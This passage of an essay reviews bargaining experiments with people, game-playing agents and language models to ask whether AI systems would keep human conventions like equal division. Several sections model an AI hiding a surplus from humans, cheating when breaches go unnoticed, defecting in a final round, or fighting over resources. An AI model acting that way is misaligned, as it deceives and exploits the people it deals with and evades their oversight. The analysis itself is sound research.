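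Fu and colleagues found that people accepted opening offers below half almost equally often from an AI (86.0 per cent) and from other people (85.3 per cent). The comparison is a little uneven because the AI offered 40 points nearly every time, while human offers varied. Still, people refused the AI's opening offer 18 times, even though each refusal cost them money. Delay cut the responder's payoff to 40 per cent of its face value, so even a counteroffer that kept all 100 points would have been worth only 40.

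People were much more accepting in the version where the AI's earnings could go towards someone else's pay: they accepted 97.6 per cent of offers below half. They were told only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so they had to work out for themselves that this AI's earnings might affect another person's pay. Refusing may seem harsher when it costs a person money as well as punishing the machine.

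People may also refuse unfair offers in order to influence what a machine does later. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool used the ultimatum game and found that people whose choices would train an AI were willing to give up money to make it fairer. This reason to enforce fairness hardly arises with a stranger they will never meet again, and it applies to an AI only while people think it is still learning from them.

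Repeated games give some reason to doubt how firm people are. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that, when people could chat before every round, 40 per cent of them played tit for tat with a human partner, answering each defection with a defection, and nobody did with the AI. Tit for tat was the most common strategy with humans, while unconditional cooperation was the most common with the AI. The AI rarely defected first, so most people had little occasion to retaliate. But when a partner did defect after a participant had threatened punishment, the participant carried out the threat only about half the time.

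### What people think a machine ought to do

Niszczota and Antoniou asked about norms directly. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated every whole-pound split of £10 in a dictator game, where one side decides and the other has no say. Either a person or a large language model acting for a person made the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the rating that most others gave, so the method is a coordination game that measures what people think is generally approved of.

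People rated the equal split as the most appropriate division whether a person or the model made it, so in this sense they do hold a machine to an equal split. But they rated eight of the eleven divisions, including the equal split, as less appropriate when the model made them. The difference was largest when the recipient got £4, at about 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

People who disapprove of a low offer may not approve of refusing it. In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States judged refusals in an ultimatum game. They thought it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model than the same offer from a person. But they thought it more appropriate to refuse an overly generous offer if it came from a model, perhaps because that offer leaves too little for the person the model represents.

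Respondents also found it about as acceptable for a model to refuse a human's offer as for a person to refuse it. So people who offer an AI too little may not see its refusal as breaking the rules. But the models in both experiments acted for people, and respondents might judge an AI differently if it bargained on its own behalf.

People can also expect a machine to act differently from how they think it should. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a game in which three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players reason the game through to the end, they all choose zero. The students chose 29 on average against other people and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose zero against the models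 said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

The students were wrong about these models, both early versions, which chose 50. In bargaining, such expectations could encourage people to ask for more than half. Someone who expects a machine to reason that a small share is better than nothing, and to cooperate, has little reason to leave it half.

### How an AI's best offer changes

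If people were more lenient with machines, an AI's best offer would fall. Suppose people accepted any offer of at least 40 per cent, and below that the chance of refusal rose in a straight line, reaching 100 per cent for an offer of zero. A selfish AI would then offer exactly 40 per cent and keep 60.

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, people accepted an offer of 40 points 86 per cent of the time. If a refusal had ended the bargaining, that offer would have earned the AI 51.6 points on average, compared with 50 for an equal split that everyone accepted. With only about 130 responses, the difference is too small to establish which offer is better. People accepted low offers from each other about as often, so they weren't being especially lenient with the AI. The experiment is better evidence for a convention of roughly equal division than for one of exactly half.

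At the acceptance rate of 97.6 per cent, the same offer would have earned 58.6 points. An AI that bargains for a company or a government might therefore have less reason to offer half than one that bargains for itself.

The equal split can also fail because people don't keep to it when they bargain with a machine. Suppose they always claim 60 of 100 units from a machine. An AI that predicts this will claim 40, and the two sides will still agree, but under a convention that favours humans. An AI that had learned only how people treat each other might claim 50 instead. The claims would then total 110, and both sides would get nothing. So an AI has to know both the human convention and whether people extend it to machines.

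A more serious problem arises if people offer an AI less than it could expect to get by fighting. If the AI has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources, it can expect to get 40 per cent of the original resources on average by fighting. The average opening offer in Osaka was 41.7 per cent to a person and 38.2 per cent to the AI, so only the offer to the AI would have been too low. Those participants faced no threat of war and might have offered more if they had, but the example shows that even a slightly lower offer could matter when it is close to the minimum the AI would accept.

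### From small stakes to disputes between powers

The sums in these experiments were small. The bonus in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment was at most £3.06, and participants in Osaka earned 2,324 yen on average. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that both offers and refusals decline as the stakes rise. If that trend held for disputes over a large part of the world's resources, people would be less willing to enforce an equal split than the experiments suggest.

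Refusing an offer also has different consequences in a war. A responder who turns down 45 per cent in an ultimatum game loses all of it. If the humans' fallback is 0.4, they lose only 0.05 by turning down 0.45, so they can hold out at little risk. If war would destroy four-fifths of the resources, an even chance of winning is worth just 0.1, and they lose 0.35 by refusing the same offer, before counting any lives lost. The ultimatum game overstates how much people lose by insisting on half in some disputes and badly understates it in others.

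People may resist more when they stand to lose something they already have. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that responders demand significantly more when the players divide losses than when they divide gains. Humans currently control nearly all the resources that an AI might want, so they could well see an equal split as giving up half of what is theirs, and might insist on much more than half.

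The participants also had no reason to fear the machine. Godazgar and colleagues leave open whether people offered less to supposed AIs because they expected them to settle for less or because they thought they deserved less. People who expected an AI to settle for less should offer more once they learn that it will refuse a low offer and can fight. Those who thought it deserved less might still offer less, and they could turn down a division that both sides would prefer to war.

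## Do AI systems follow human conventions, and is it strategy or habit?

An AI may offer people an equal split because it has worked out that they will insist on one, or because it has learned from human examples to divide things that way. As long as offering half is also its best strategy, its behaviour doesn't reveal which reason applies. Researchers can tell the two reasons apart when the AI would gain by breaking the convention, for example because its opponent can no longer retaliate. They have studied such cases with agents built to win games and, more recently, with language models.

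### Learning without human examples

Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, improving by playing against copies of themselves. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess and Go, self-play has produced superhuman agents without any human examples. Games that involve cooperation are harder, because a move may work only if the other players expect it. Self-play can settle on any of many conventions, and people may use only a few of them.

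Diplomacy, a board game about the control of Europe, shows how hard it can be to coordinate without talking. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres and reveal their orders at the same moment. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attacker's order. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so two players who would both gain from attacking a third have to guess who will attack, who will support, and where. Schelling's coin game posed the same problem on a smaller scale.

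Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player variant, with nobody to ally with, DORA beat top human players, averaging 78 per cent after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, they placed one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent of the points each, but DORA got 11 per cent. When one SearchBot joined six DORAs instead, SearchBot got 1.1 per cent. So DORA was a strong player, but much of its strength depended on having partners with the same conventions.

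Those conventions seem to have arisen by chance during training. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA a second time from a different random starting point, then placed one copy from each run among six copies from the other. The lone copies scored only 7.5 and 3.2 per cent, apparently because the two runs had learned incompatible ways of playing.

DORA had never seen a human game, so these results don't count against the claim that an AI able to predict human expectations would comply with them. They do show that an AI needs evidence about people, as well as strategic ability, to predict those expectations.

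### Keeping an agent close to human play

One remedy is to train an agent on human games first and then improve it through self-play. One such agent scored 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots, far better than DORA. But these agents can still drift from human play as self-play continues.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore added a penalty for leaving human play. Each player i maximises

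u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here π_i is the player's policy, the probability that it chooses each move, and π_−i is the other players' policies. The first term, u_i, is the player's expected score. The policy τ_i comes from a network trained to imitate human moves. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π_i is from τ_i. It is zero when the two match and grows as the player favours moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

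If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy under this objective gives each move a probability proportional to

τ_i(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the average score that move a leads to. Suppose people choose move A nine times in ten and move B once in ten, and B is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, the agent plays B 23 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.01, it plays B almost always. An agent with a small λ will drop a human habit as soon as dropping it pays.

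The resulting agent, Diplodocus, uses different values of λ for itself and for others. To predict moves, it treats the players as a mixture of types, with λ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1, so some of them stay close to human play. It chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn. It therefore predicts that others will keep to human conventions but keeps to them itself mainly where that raises its score, which is very close to instrumental compliance.

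Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score against humans |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull towards human play | 26% |
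| BRBot | Best reply to simulated humans | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% |

Diplodocus-High ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. Each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best humans.

BRBot is the closest match to the AI in the argument. During training it was not penalised for departing from human play and maximised only its own score against simulated people. It still did much better than DORA and well above the 14.3 per cent that equal players would get. Conventions about who supports whose attack are very different from a norm of equal division, but BRBot had no incentive to follow human conventions for their own sake and still learned to work with them because its partners kept to them.

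### What language models offer

Unlike DORA, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent in ultimatum games, much as people do, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

In Nash demand games, Anthropic's models claimed only 32 to 41 per cent of the total on average. Against someone who claims half, that leaves 9 to 18 per cent unclaimed, so a model that had worked out the best reply to a convention of equal division would mostly claim 50. However, the averages could include many claims of exactly 50 alongside some very low ones, and a model that expected greedy opponents would have reason to ask for less.

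The models behaved alike in games of pure competition or coordination and very differently in games where a player gives something up by cooperating. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Two players who both reason well can still make different choices in a repeated game if they expect different behaviour from their opponents. However, Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, which suggests that the differences come more from training.

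Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, studied the ultimatum game in more detail. They told six models to divide sums from $10 to $10,000, either for themselves or as advisers to a person, and said that the responder was either a human or another AI. They also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept as a responder.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
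|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The larger Llama model's average offer of 44 per cent is similar to human offers, but it combines two extremes. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that, with a $10 stake and an AI responder, this model offered about 92 per cent when it played for itself and advised people to offer about 20 per cent. Most of the models would also accept the smaller shares that people tend to offer machines.

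#### Offers to humans and to other AIs

A strategic proposer should offer more to a human than to an AI that will accept almost anything. Four of the six models did offer humans more, by about 27 percentage points for DeepSeek, 13 for the smaller Llama model, and 7 each for GPT-5 mini and Mistral. The larger Llama model showed no clear difference. Gemma offered humans 24 points less, which is hard to explain as strategy.

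Even GPT-5 mini, which came closest to the textbook selfish player, did not raise its offers nearly enough when bargaining with humans. When it divided $10 on its own behalf, it offered another AI about 7 per cent and a human about 18 per cent. If the chance that a person accepts is twice the share offered, as in the earlier example, an offer of 18 per cent earns the proposer about 30 per cent of the money on average, while an equal split earns 50 per cent.

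Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much the models lost this way. They assumed that a human accepts any offer of at least 25 per cent, so a proposer can keep at most 75 per cent. For an AI responder, they used the same model's stated minimum. GPT-5 mini, playing for itself, gave up about 8 per cent of the attainable payoff against an AI and about 60 per cent against a human, because many of its offers to humans fell below the threshold. The larger Llama model gave up 96 per cent against an AI because it offered nearly everything.

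The models' stated reasons sound strategic. Many models describe rejection as the main danger and fairness as a way to avoid it, as we would expect if they followed the convention only because it served their interests. But some wrongly call the game "zero-sum" or recommend tit for tat in a game with a single round. Many also move away from equal splits when the stakes or the opponent change, while still using the language of fairness. Araujo and Uhlig warn that these explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. Mistral, for instance, said it kept only $1 of $10 to make sure an AI would accept, although a far smaller offer would have been enough.

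### The last round of a repeated game

A repeated game with a known end is a cleaner test of whether an AI follows a convention out of strategy or habit. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The instructions tell both players that there will be ten rounds.

Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat. Cooperating in every round earns 30 points, while defecting in every round earns only 14. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32, because the opponent has no eleventh round to respond in. Someone who cooperates only for advantage will defect in round ten, while someone who values cooperation may keep cooperating and score 2 points fewer.

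In theory, two players who are both known to be selfish and rational shouldn't cooperate in a ten-round game. Both will defect in round ten whatever happens, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Selfish players can still cooperate if each thinks the other might be a genuine cooperator, much as a rational bargainer in Abreu and Gul's model gains from seeming obstinate.

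Affonso found both patterns. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in round one, stayed above 54 per cent through round nine, and never cooperated in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in round one and still did so 57 per cent of the time in round ten. In comparable experiments, people usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round, so neither model was just reproducing average human behaviour. The figures for the models pool several games in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff, including games about shared resources.

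Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that its written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. A simpler explanation is that Claude mostly copies its opponent's previous move. It cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection. If 59 per cent of its opponents cooperated in round nine, those two rates would produce 57 per cent cooperation in round ten. If so, Claude's cooperation fell from nearly 100 per cent because opponents had defected, not because it had become less committed to cooperating.

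Copying a cooperative opponent in the last round still loses points, so this explanation also counts against pure calculation. It leaves open whether Claude values reciprocity or follows a rule without considering which round it is in. Affonso also can't rule out that the model lacks the inclination to reason backwards from the end. One test would be to tell the model before the last round that cooperating will lose it points, and see whether it stops cooperating. A value should survive at least a small loss, while a habit might not.

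Gemini's defection is ambiguous too. The model could have worked out the payoffs, or it could have repeated the standard textbook advice to defect in the last round without working out anything. Changing the payoffs to make that advice wrong would help to distinguish these explanations. The evidence for both models is also fairly limited, since each faced only scripted opponents and played each combination of game and opponent once.

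### Guessing what people will choose

The argument also holds only if an AI can predict what people will find obvious. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version, each player had to pick an item from a list and match the choice of an unseen partner.

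The coordination score is the chance that two randomly chosen players pick the same option, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement scores 5. A mixed group of models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

The models sometimes failed to choose what people chose. Given five times of the week, people in Nottingham overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Given a list of prizes, people chose money and the models most often chose chocolate. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to favour 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime.

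When Aharon and colleagues raised the reasoning level of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, its coordination stayed the same or got worse. The model often wrote an elaborate analysis and then chose the first item on the list, although the order was random. At the highest reasoning level, it often chose 1978 when given a prompt about Nottingham, because Nottingham Forest had won the football league that year. This is the same kind of mistake as choosing Bacharach's wavy block when the other player hasn't noticed it.

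The models did much better when the prompt told them that they were from Nottingham or Amsterdam and that their partner was a person from the same city. They then matched or exceeded the human scores in both cities, and chose Saturday night in nearly every case. The original prompt had told them that their partner was another language model, so their odd choices are weak evidence that they can't predict people. The improvement suggests that they can often predict a partner's choice once they know that the partner is human.

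Models can score highly with each other without matching people, though. One question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida. When a different prompt told the models to choose the option least like the others, they nearly all chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their score of 2.86 almost equalled the human score of 2.88, but a model and a person would usually have chosen different places.

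Aharon and colleagues also mixed answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. With the original prompt, the mixed group scored 0.54 lower than people alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham questions. The culture prompt reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49. An equal split is surely easier to guess than a favourite American state, so models would probably predict human claims in a simple division better than these results suggest. The results may be a better guide to disputes where it isn't clear what the parties should divide equally.

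### Bargaining styles

In more complex bargaining, human conventions are often rough rules rather than exact equal splits. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour except green had a different value for each player, and players knew only their own values. Groups of language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and groups of Bayesian agents then played the same games. The Bayesian agents are programs that estimate the other players' values from the trades they accept or refuse, then propose the trade with the highest expected profit.

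People tended to offer one chip for one chip. Both players then give up the same number of chips, which everyone can see, but they don't gain equally. Suppose I value blue chips at 20 cents and you value them at 90, and we both value green chips at 50 cents. If I give you three blue chips for three green ones, I gain 90 cents and you gain $1.20. A Bayesian agent in my place that assumes you accept any profit might ask for five green chips instead. It would then gain $1.90 and leave you 20 cents.

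The Bayesian agents' proposals were often refused, but their groups still achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the largest possible total gain. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59 per cent and GPT-4o 62 per cent. The language models bargained very differently from people. They made generous proposals, sometimes offering up to five chips for one, and other models readily accepted.

The three types of player never played each other. The Bayesian agents did well without the human convention because their partners didn't follow it either, and they might do much worse with people who turn down lopsided trades. Qian and colleagues worry that people who learn that language models concede easily may start to demand more from them. People were offering roughly equal trades, so the generosity of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, doesn't look like a calculated response to human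 expectations.

### Training models to bargain

Models might lose human habits if developers reward them for profit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer and a seller who each know only their own price limit. If the buyer will pay up to $100 and the seller will accept as little as $60, a deal creates a gain of $40, and a price of $80 splits it equally. Neither side can work out that price without knowing the other's limit.

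In 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, the most successful model opened with an aggressive price and then made measured concessions. It got the largest share of the gain and reached agreement most often. Models that conceded quickly did badly on both measures as buyers.

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller models in two stages. In the first, the models imitated AI-generated negotiations. This roughly doubled their share of the gain but made them reach fewer deals. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded the models for their results against one fixed opponent. They then reached more deals but lost some of the extra share. The reward did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal, so the models learned to make deals.

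This doesn't show whether training moves models away from human splits, because their opponents were other models and a doubled share could be closer to half or further from it, depending on where the model started. An earlier project provides clearer evidence. Bergemann and colleagues report that Green and Plunkett trained agents on past eBay negotiations, and that these agents outperformed human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. The agents departed from the human behaviour they had learned from when doing so was profitable. Similarly, in Diplomacy, agents that began with human play drifted from it when they trained only against copies of themselves.

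Training on human feedback does not necessarily restore equal splits. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked 180 people to compare negotiations and used their judgements to build a score for AI buyers. The score gives roughly equal weight to the buyer's share of the gain, how far it pushed down the opening price, and whether it got the product it wanted. People judging a buyer's negotiator apparently want it to get a good price, so a model trained on this score would learn to take more than half when it could.

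### How much of this is calculation?

Aharon and colleagues also tested GPT-oss-120B in the Bargaining Table game, where one can check whether the model found a selfish best reply. Two players see discs of different values on a board, and each separately assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, each loses a fifth of the disc's value.

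Suppose the other player will leave you a disc worth v with probability h. Claiming it earns hv − 0.2(1 − h)v on average. Leaving it earns −0.2hv on average, because you both lose if they leave it too. So claiming is better whenever h is greater than one-seventh. The penalty for overclaiming is so small here that a selfish player should claim most of the discs.

The researchers matched GPT-oss-120B's choices with those university students had made in the same games. The model earned 29.1 points against these students, while a simple program that claimed every disc would have earned 37.5. The students' choices left the other player a little under half of the total value. The model's play was closest to that of a cooperative program that gives each disc to the nearest player. When the researchers told the model to maximise its own payoff, its average fell slightly, from 28.5 to 27.3. If it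 had been holding back out of generosity, that instruction should have raised its earnings, so it more likely failed to work out how much it could safely claim.

On this evidence, language models bargain more from habits learned in training than from calculation, though human examples are only one source of those habits. Giving away 90 per cent of the money is not a human convention or a sensible reply to one, and Araujo and Uhlig suspect that it comes from training models to be helpful. The clearest signs of calculation are Gemini 3 Pro's defection in the last round and the larger offers that several models make to humans, but both could have other explanations. Several of the tested models are small or date from 2024, and the most successful negotiators in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament already combined firmness with well-timed concessions.

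An AI that follows a convention out of habit can keep following it when incentives would lead a strategic AI to abandon it, but the next round of training may remove the habit. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

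## Can humans rely on a convention that the other side keeps only while it pays?

If an AI keeps to a convention only for advantage, that advantage can disappear even if neither side becomes stronger. This can happen when humans can't see how much there is to divide, when they can't penalise the AI for taking too much, or when the two sides won't deal with each other again. Experimenters have put people in similar positions. Many people also offer equal splits for advantage, so their behaviour gives some idea of how an AI with the same motive would act.

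### When only one side knows the total

In *Two-Level Ultimatum Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1996), Guth, Huck and Ockenfels had one player offer an amount to two others, who then divided it between themselves in an ultimatum game. The sum available could be large or small. Everyone knew the odds, but only the first player knew which it was. Most first players with the large sum offered two-thirds of the small one, which would have been the two others' equal share if the sum had been small.

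If all three players shared equally, two of them would together get two-thirds. Suppose the small sum is 30 and the large one is 60. If the first player offers the other two 20, it looks like an equal three-way split of 30, with 10 left for the first player. If the sum is really 60, the first player keeps 40.

An equal split can also mislead when both sides can count what they are dividing. In Kagel, Kim and Moser's *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs* (1996), players bargained over chips that were worth three times as much money to one side as to the other, and some players knew more than others about the exchange rates. Suppose there are 100 chips, each worth 30 cents to A and 10 cents to B. An equal split of the chips gives A $15 and B $5. To earn $7.50 each, A would have to take 25 chips and B 75. Kagel and colleagues found that proposers generally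 favoured whichever definition of fairness suited them. Responders refused more often when a proposer had knowingly offered unequal amounts of money than when a similar offer was clearly unintentional. An AI that seemed not to know what its offer was worth to humans might therefore face fewer refusals.

Whether players keep to such a split depends largely on what the disadvantaged side knows. Isoni and colleagues describe experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and others in which two players divided 100 points. Each point gave a player a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize, and one player's prize was bigger. The players tended to split the points equally unless the one with the smaller prize knew both values, in which case agreements moved towards equal expected winnings.

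Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, measured how much people gain from this kind of secrecy. They had 374 people trade for 30 rounds as buyers or sellers. A good was worth 70 or 90 to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30, and the buyer made one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the value is 90 and the cost is 10, trade creates a gain of 80, and a price of 50 splits it equally. A price of 40 would be an equal split if the good were worth only 70, but a buyer who pays 40 for a good worth 90 keeps 50 of the 80.

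Buyers did something close to this. Those who knew the seller's cost and had the higher value offered 6.8 units less on average when the seller couldn't see that value. In the last ten rounds, hiding the value reduced the sellers' share of the possible gain from 39.0 to 34.5 per cent, but sellers refused about as many offers as before. Sellers also overestimated how often low offers came from buyers with the lower value. The sellers' loss was fairly small, but the difference in value that buyers could hide was also fairly small.

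Other experiments suggest that openness helps. *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) found that both offers and refusals increased when responders knew the size of the sum. *Being Fair or Appearing Fair* (Pillutla and Murnighan, 1995) found that proposers made apparently fair offers only when responders knew the amounts or when third parties labelled the offers as fair or unfair. Responders ignored these labels and reacted to the size of the offer. Outside auditors might therefore influence what an AI offers even if the people receiving the offer largely ignore them.

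A hidden surplus leads to war only if humans reject what they are offered, which they may do if they suspect that something is hidden. Suppose the total is either 100 or 200, and the AI will concede half of the true total but no more. Humans who claim 50 always get it, but those who claim 100 get it only if the total is 200. If they get nothing when bargaining fails, claiming 100 is better for them once they think the larger total is more likely than not. An AI that really has only 100 will then refuse. Telling humans the truth won't settle the matter, because an AI hiding another 100 would say the same thing. The AI that has only 100 would therefore gain from letting humans inspect what it has.

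### When refusal costs the other side nothing

A proposer in an ultimatum game may offer half out of fairness or for fear of a refusal. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, separated these reasons by comparing ultimatum games with dictator games, where the recipient can't refuse. When the players bargained for real money, the results of the two games differed significantly, and doubling the sum didn't change this. According to Cooper and Kagel (2009), in *Other Regarding Preferences*, the most common offer fell from half in the ultimatum game to zero in the dictator game. But Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, describe more giving in the $10 version alone, where 79 per cent of dictators gave something, 20 per cent gave half, and the most common gift was $3.

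Fear of refusal therefore explains much of the generosity in ultimatum games, though some people give half even when the other side can't refuse. The gap between ultimatum and dictator offers may vary by country. *Social preferences across different populations*, which combined 96 observations of ultimatum games with 144 of dictator games, was less likely to find a gap in less economically developed countries.

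A right to refuse gives little protection if using it hurts only the person who refuses. Bolton and Zwick tested this in an experiment that Bolton and colleagues describe. Proposers chose between splitting $4 equally and an unequal split, such as $3.80 for themselves and 20 cents for the responder. In one version, a responder who refused the unequal split got nothing, but the proposer still got paid. Over the last five rounds, every pair in this version ended with the unequal split, compared with 30 per cent of pairs in a version where a refusal left both players with nothing. Humans would be in the same weak position as responders in the first version if an AI lost nothing when they walked away.

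When refusing an offer leaves both sides worse off, even infrequent refusals may be enough to keep offers close to equal. Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment by Slonim and Roth in the Slovak Republic with stakes of up to three months' wages. Responders refused 26 per cent of offers below half at the lowest stakes and 14 per cent at the highest, yet the average offer fell only from 45 to 43 per cent.

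People can enforce a convention without valuing it. Carpenter (2003), in *Is fairness used instrumentally?*, measured the preferences of 120 students before they bargained by having them make 24 choices between pairs of payoffs for themselves and a stranger. On this measure, 59 per cent were egoists, who cared mainly about their own payoff, and 26 per cent were cooperative. The egoists made offers like those of cooperative players when greed was likely to cost them, and tried lower offers when they thought responders might accept. Most refusals came from egoists and from competitive players, who wanted to do better than the other person. If this holds more widely, an AI could face pressure to offer half even from people who don't care about equality.

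### When the dealings end

Humans who can't punish a breach immediately may be able to punish it later. Suppose an AI and humans divide 100 units every year. The AI gets 50 by keeping to the convention. In any year it could take 80 by cheating, but the humans would then stop cooperating and it would get only 40 in each later year. Let δ be the chance each year that the relationship continues for another year. On average, an AI that always keeps to the convention earns

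50/(1 − δ),

while one that cheats now earns

80 + 40δ/(1 − δ).

The AI does better by keeping to the convention when δ is above 0.75. The convention can then last indefinitely, because the AI faces the same choice every year and decides the same way. Patience strengthened the AI in a stand-off, but here it helps the humans, because an AI that cares about the distant future has more to lose by cheating.

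The condition is harder to meet if humans can miss a breach. If they notice a breach with probability q, and an unnoticed breach has no consequences, the AI has reason to comply only when δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 3/q. The chance of continuing, δ, must be above 0.86 if humans notice half of all breaches, and above 0.97 if they notice one in ten.

Announcing the last round in advance can remove the incentive to cooperate, as it seemed to for Gemini 3 Pro, which stopped cooperating in that round. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month also has little future income to protect, unless it cares what its successor will get. Repeated bargaining can support a convention that favours humans as well as an equal one. With these payoffs, the threat of losing cooperation could hold the AI to a share of 45 if δ were above 0.875.

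### Which conventions last

A convention can also weaken gradually through small breaches. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) trained groups of 12 students in one of four conventions for a demand game. The students played for lottery tickets, each worth a 1 per cent chance of winning $10. They switched unpredictably between two roles, one of which could get up to 10 tickets per game and the other up to 5. They trained in ten practice games against simulated opponents whose claims moved gradually towards one of the conventions, then played 40 games against each other.

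| Convention | Tickets for each role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1 and 4.1 | Groups abandoned it |
| Shares in proportion to the most each role could get | 6.8 and 3.4 | Groups stayed fairly close |
| Largest product of the two gains | 8.4 and 2.9 | Groups stayed very close |
| Largest total | 9.9 and 2.1 | Groups abandoned it |

By the end, the median claims in the groups trained to divide equally were 6.35 to 7.2 tickets in the stronger role and 3.35 to 3.6 in the weaker one. When these groups began playing each other, a player could gain about six cents per game by changing a typical claim. By the last games, the possible gain had fallen to about a tenth of a cent.

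In this game, the computer sometimes accepted claims that added up to slightly more than the total available. The probability of acceptance fell gradually as the excess grew, reaching zero at 10 per cent. If the earlier demand game over 100 units worked this way, and claims totalling 101 went through 99 times in 100, a player who claimed 51 while the other claimed 50 would earn 50.49 on average, more than the 50 from claiming an equal share.

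When two sides value what they are dividing equally and have the same fallback, this pressure affects both in the same way and should leave each with about half. When their positions differ, as they may well between humans and an AI, it pushes the split away from equal.

The students seem to have followed their own advantage in each game. Groups trained in the convention with the largest total, which would have given them an average of 6 tickets, moved to divisions with a smaller total. The drift away from equal gains may still have harmed nobody, since the students took both roles. One group moved from 4.1 tickets each to 6.9 and 3.45, which raised its average to about 5.2. But an AI and humans wouldn't trade roles, so their gains wouldn't even out in this way. The students' screens showed them how to find the most profitable claim, which might partly explain the result, but groups without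 that aid also abandoned equal gains.

### Gauthier's case for keeping bargains

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational agent would not remain an opportunist. People prefer to make agreements with those they expect to keep them, so someone with a lasting disposition to keep fair bargains gets opportunities that an opportunist doesn't. Gauthier called such people constrained maximisers. They pursue their own ends but keep fair agreements with one another even when they could gain by cheating. If the argument holds for AI, a system that cared nothing about equality could still have a selfish reason to become trustworthy.

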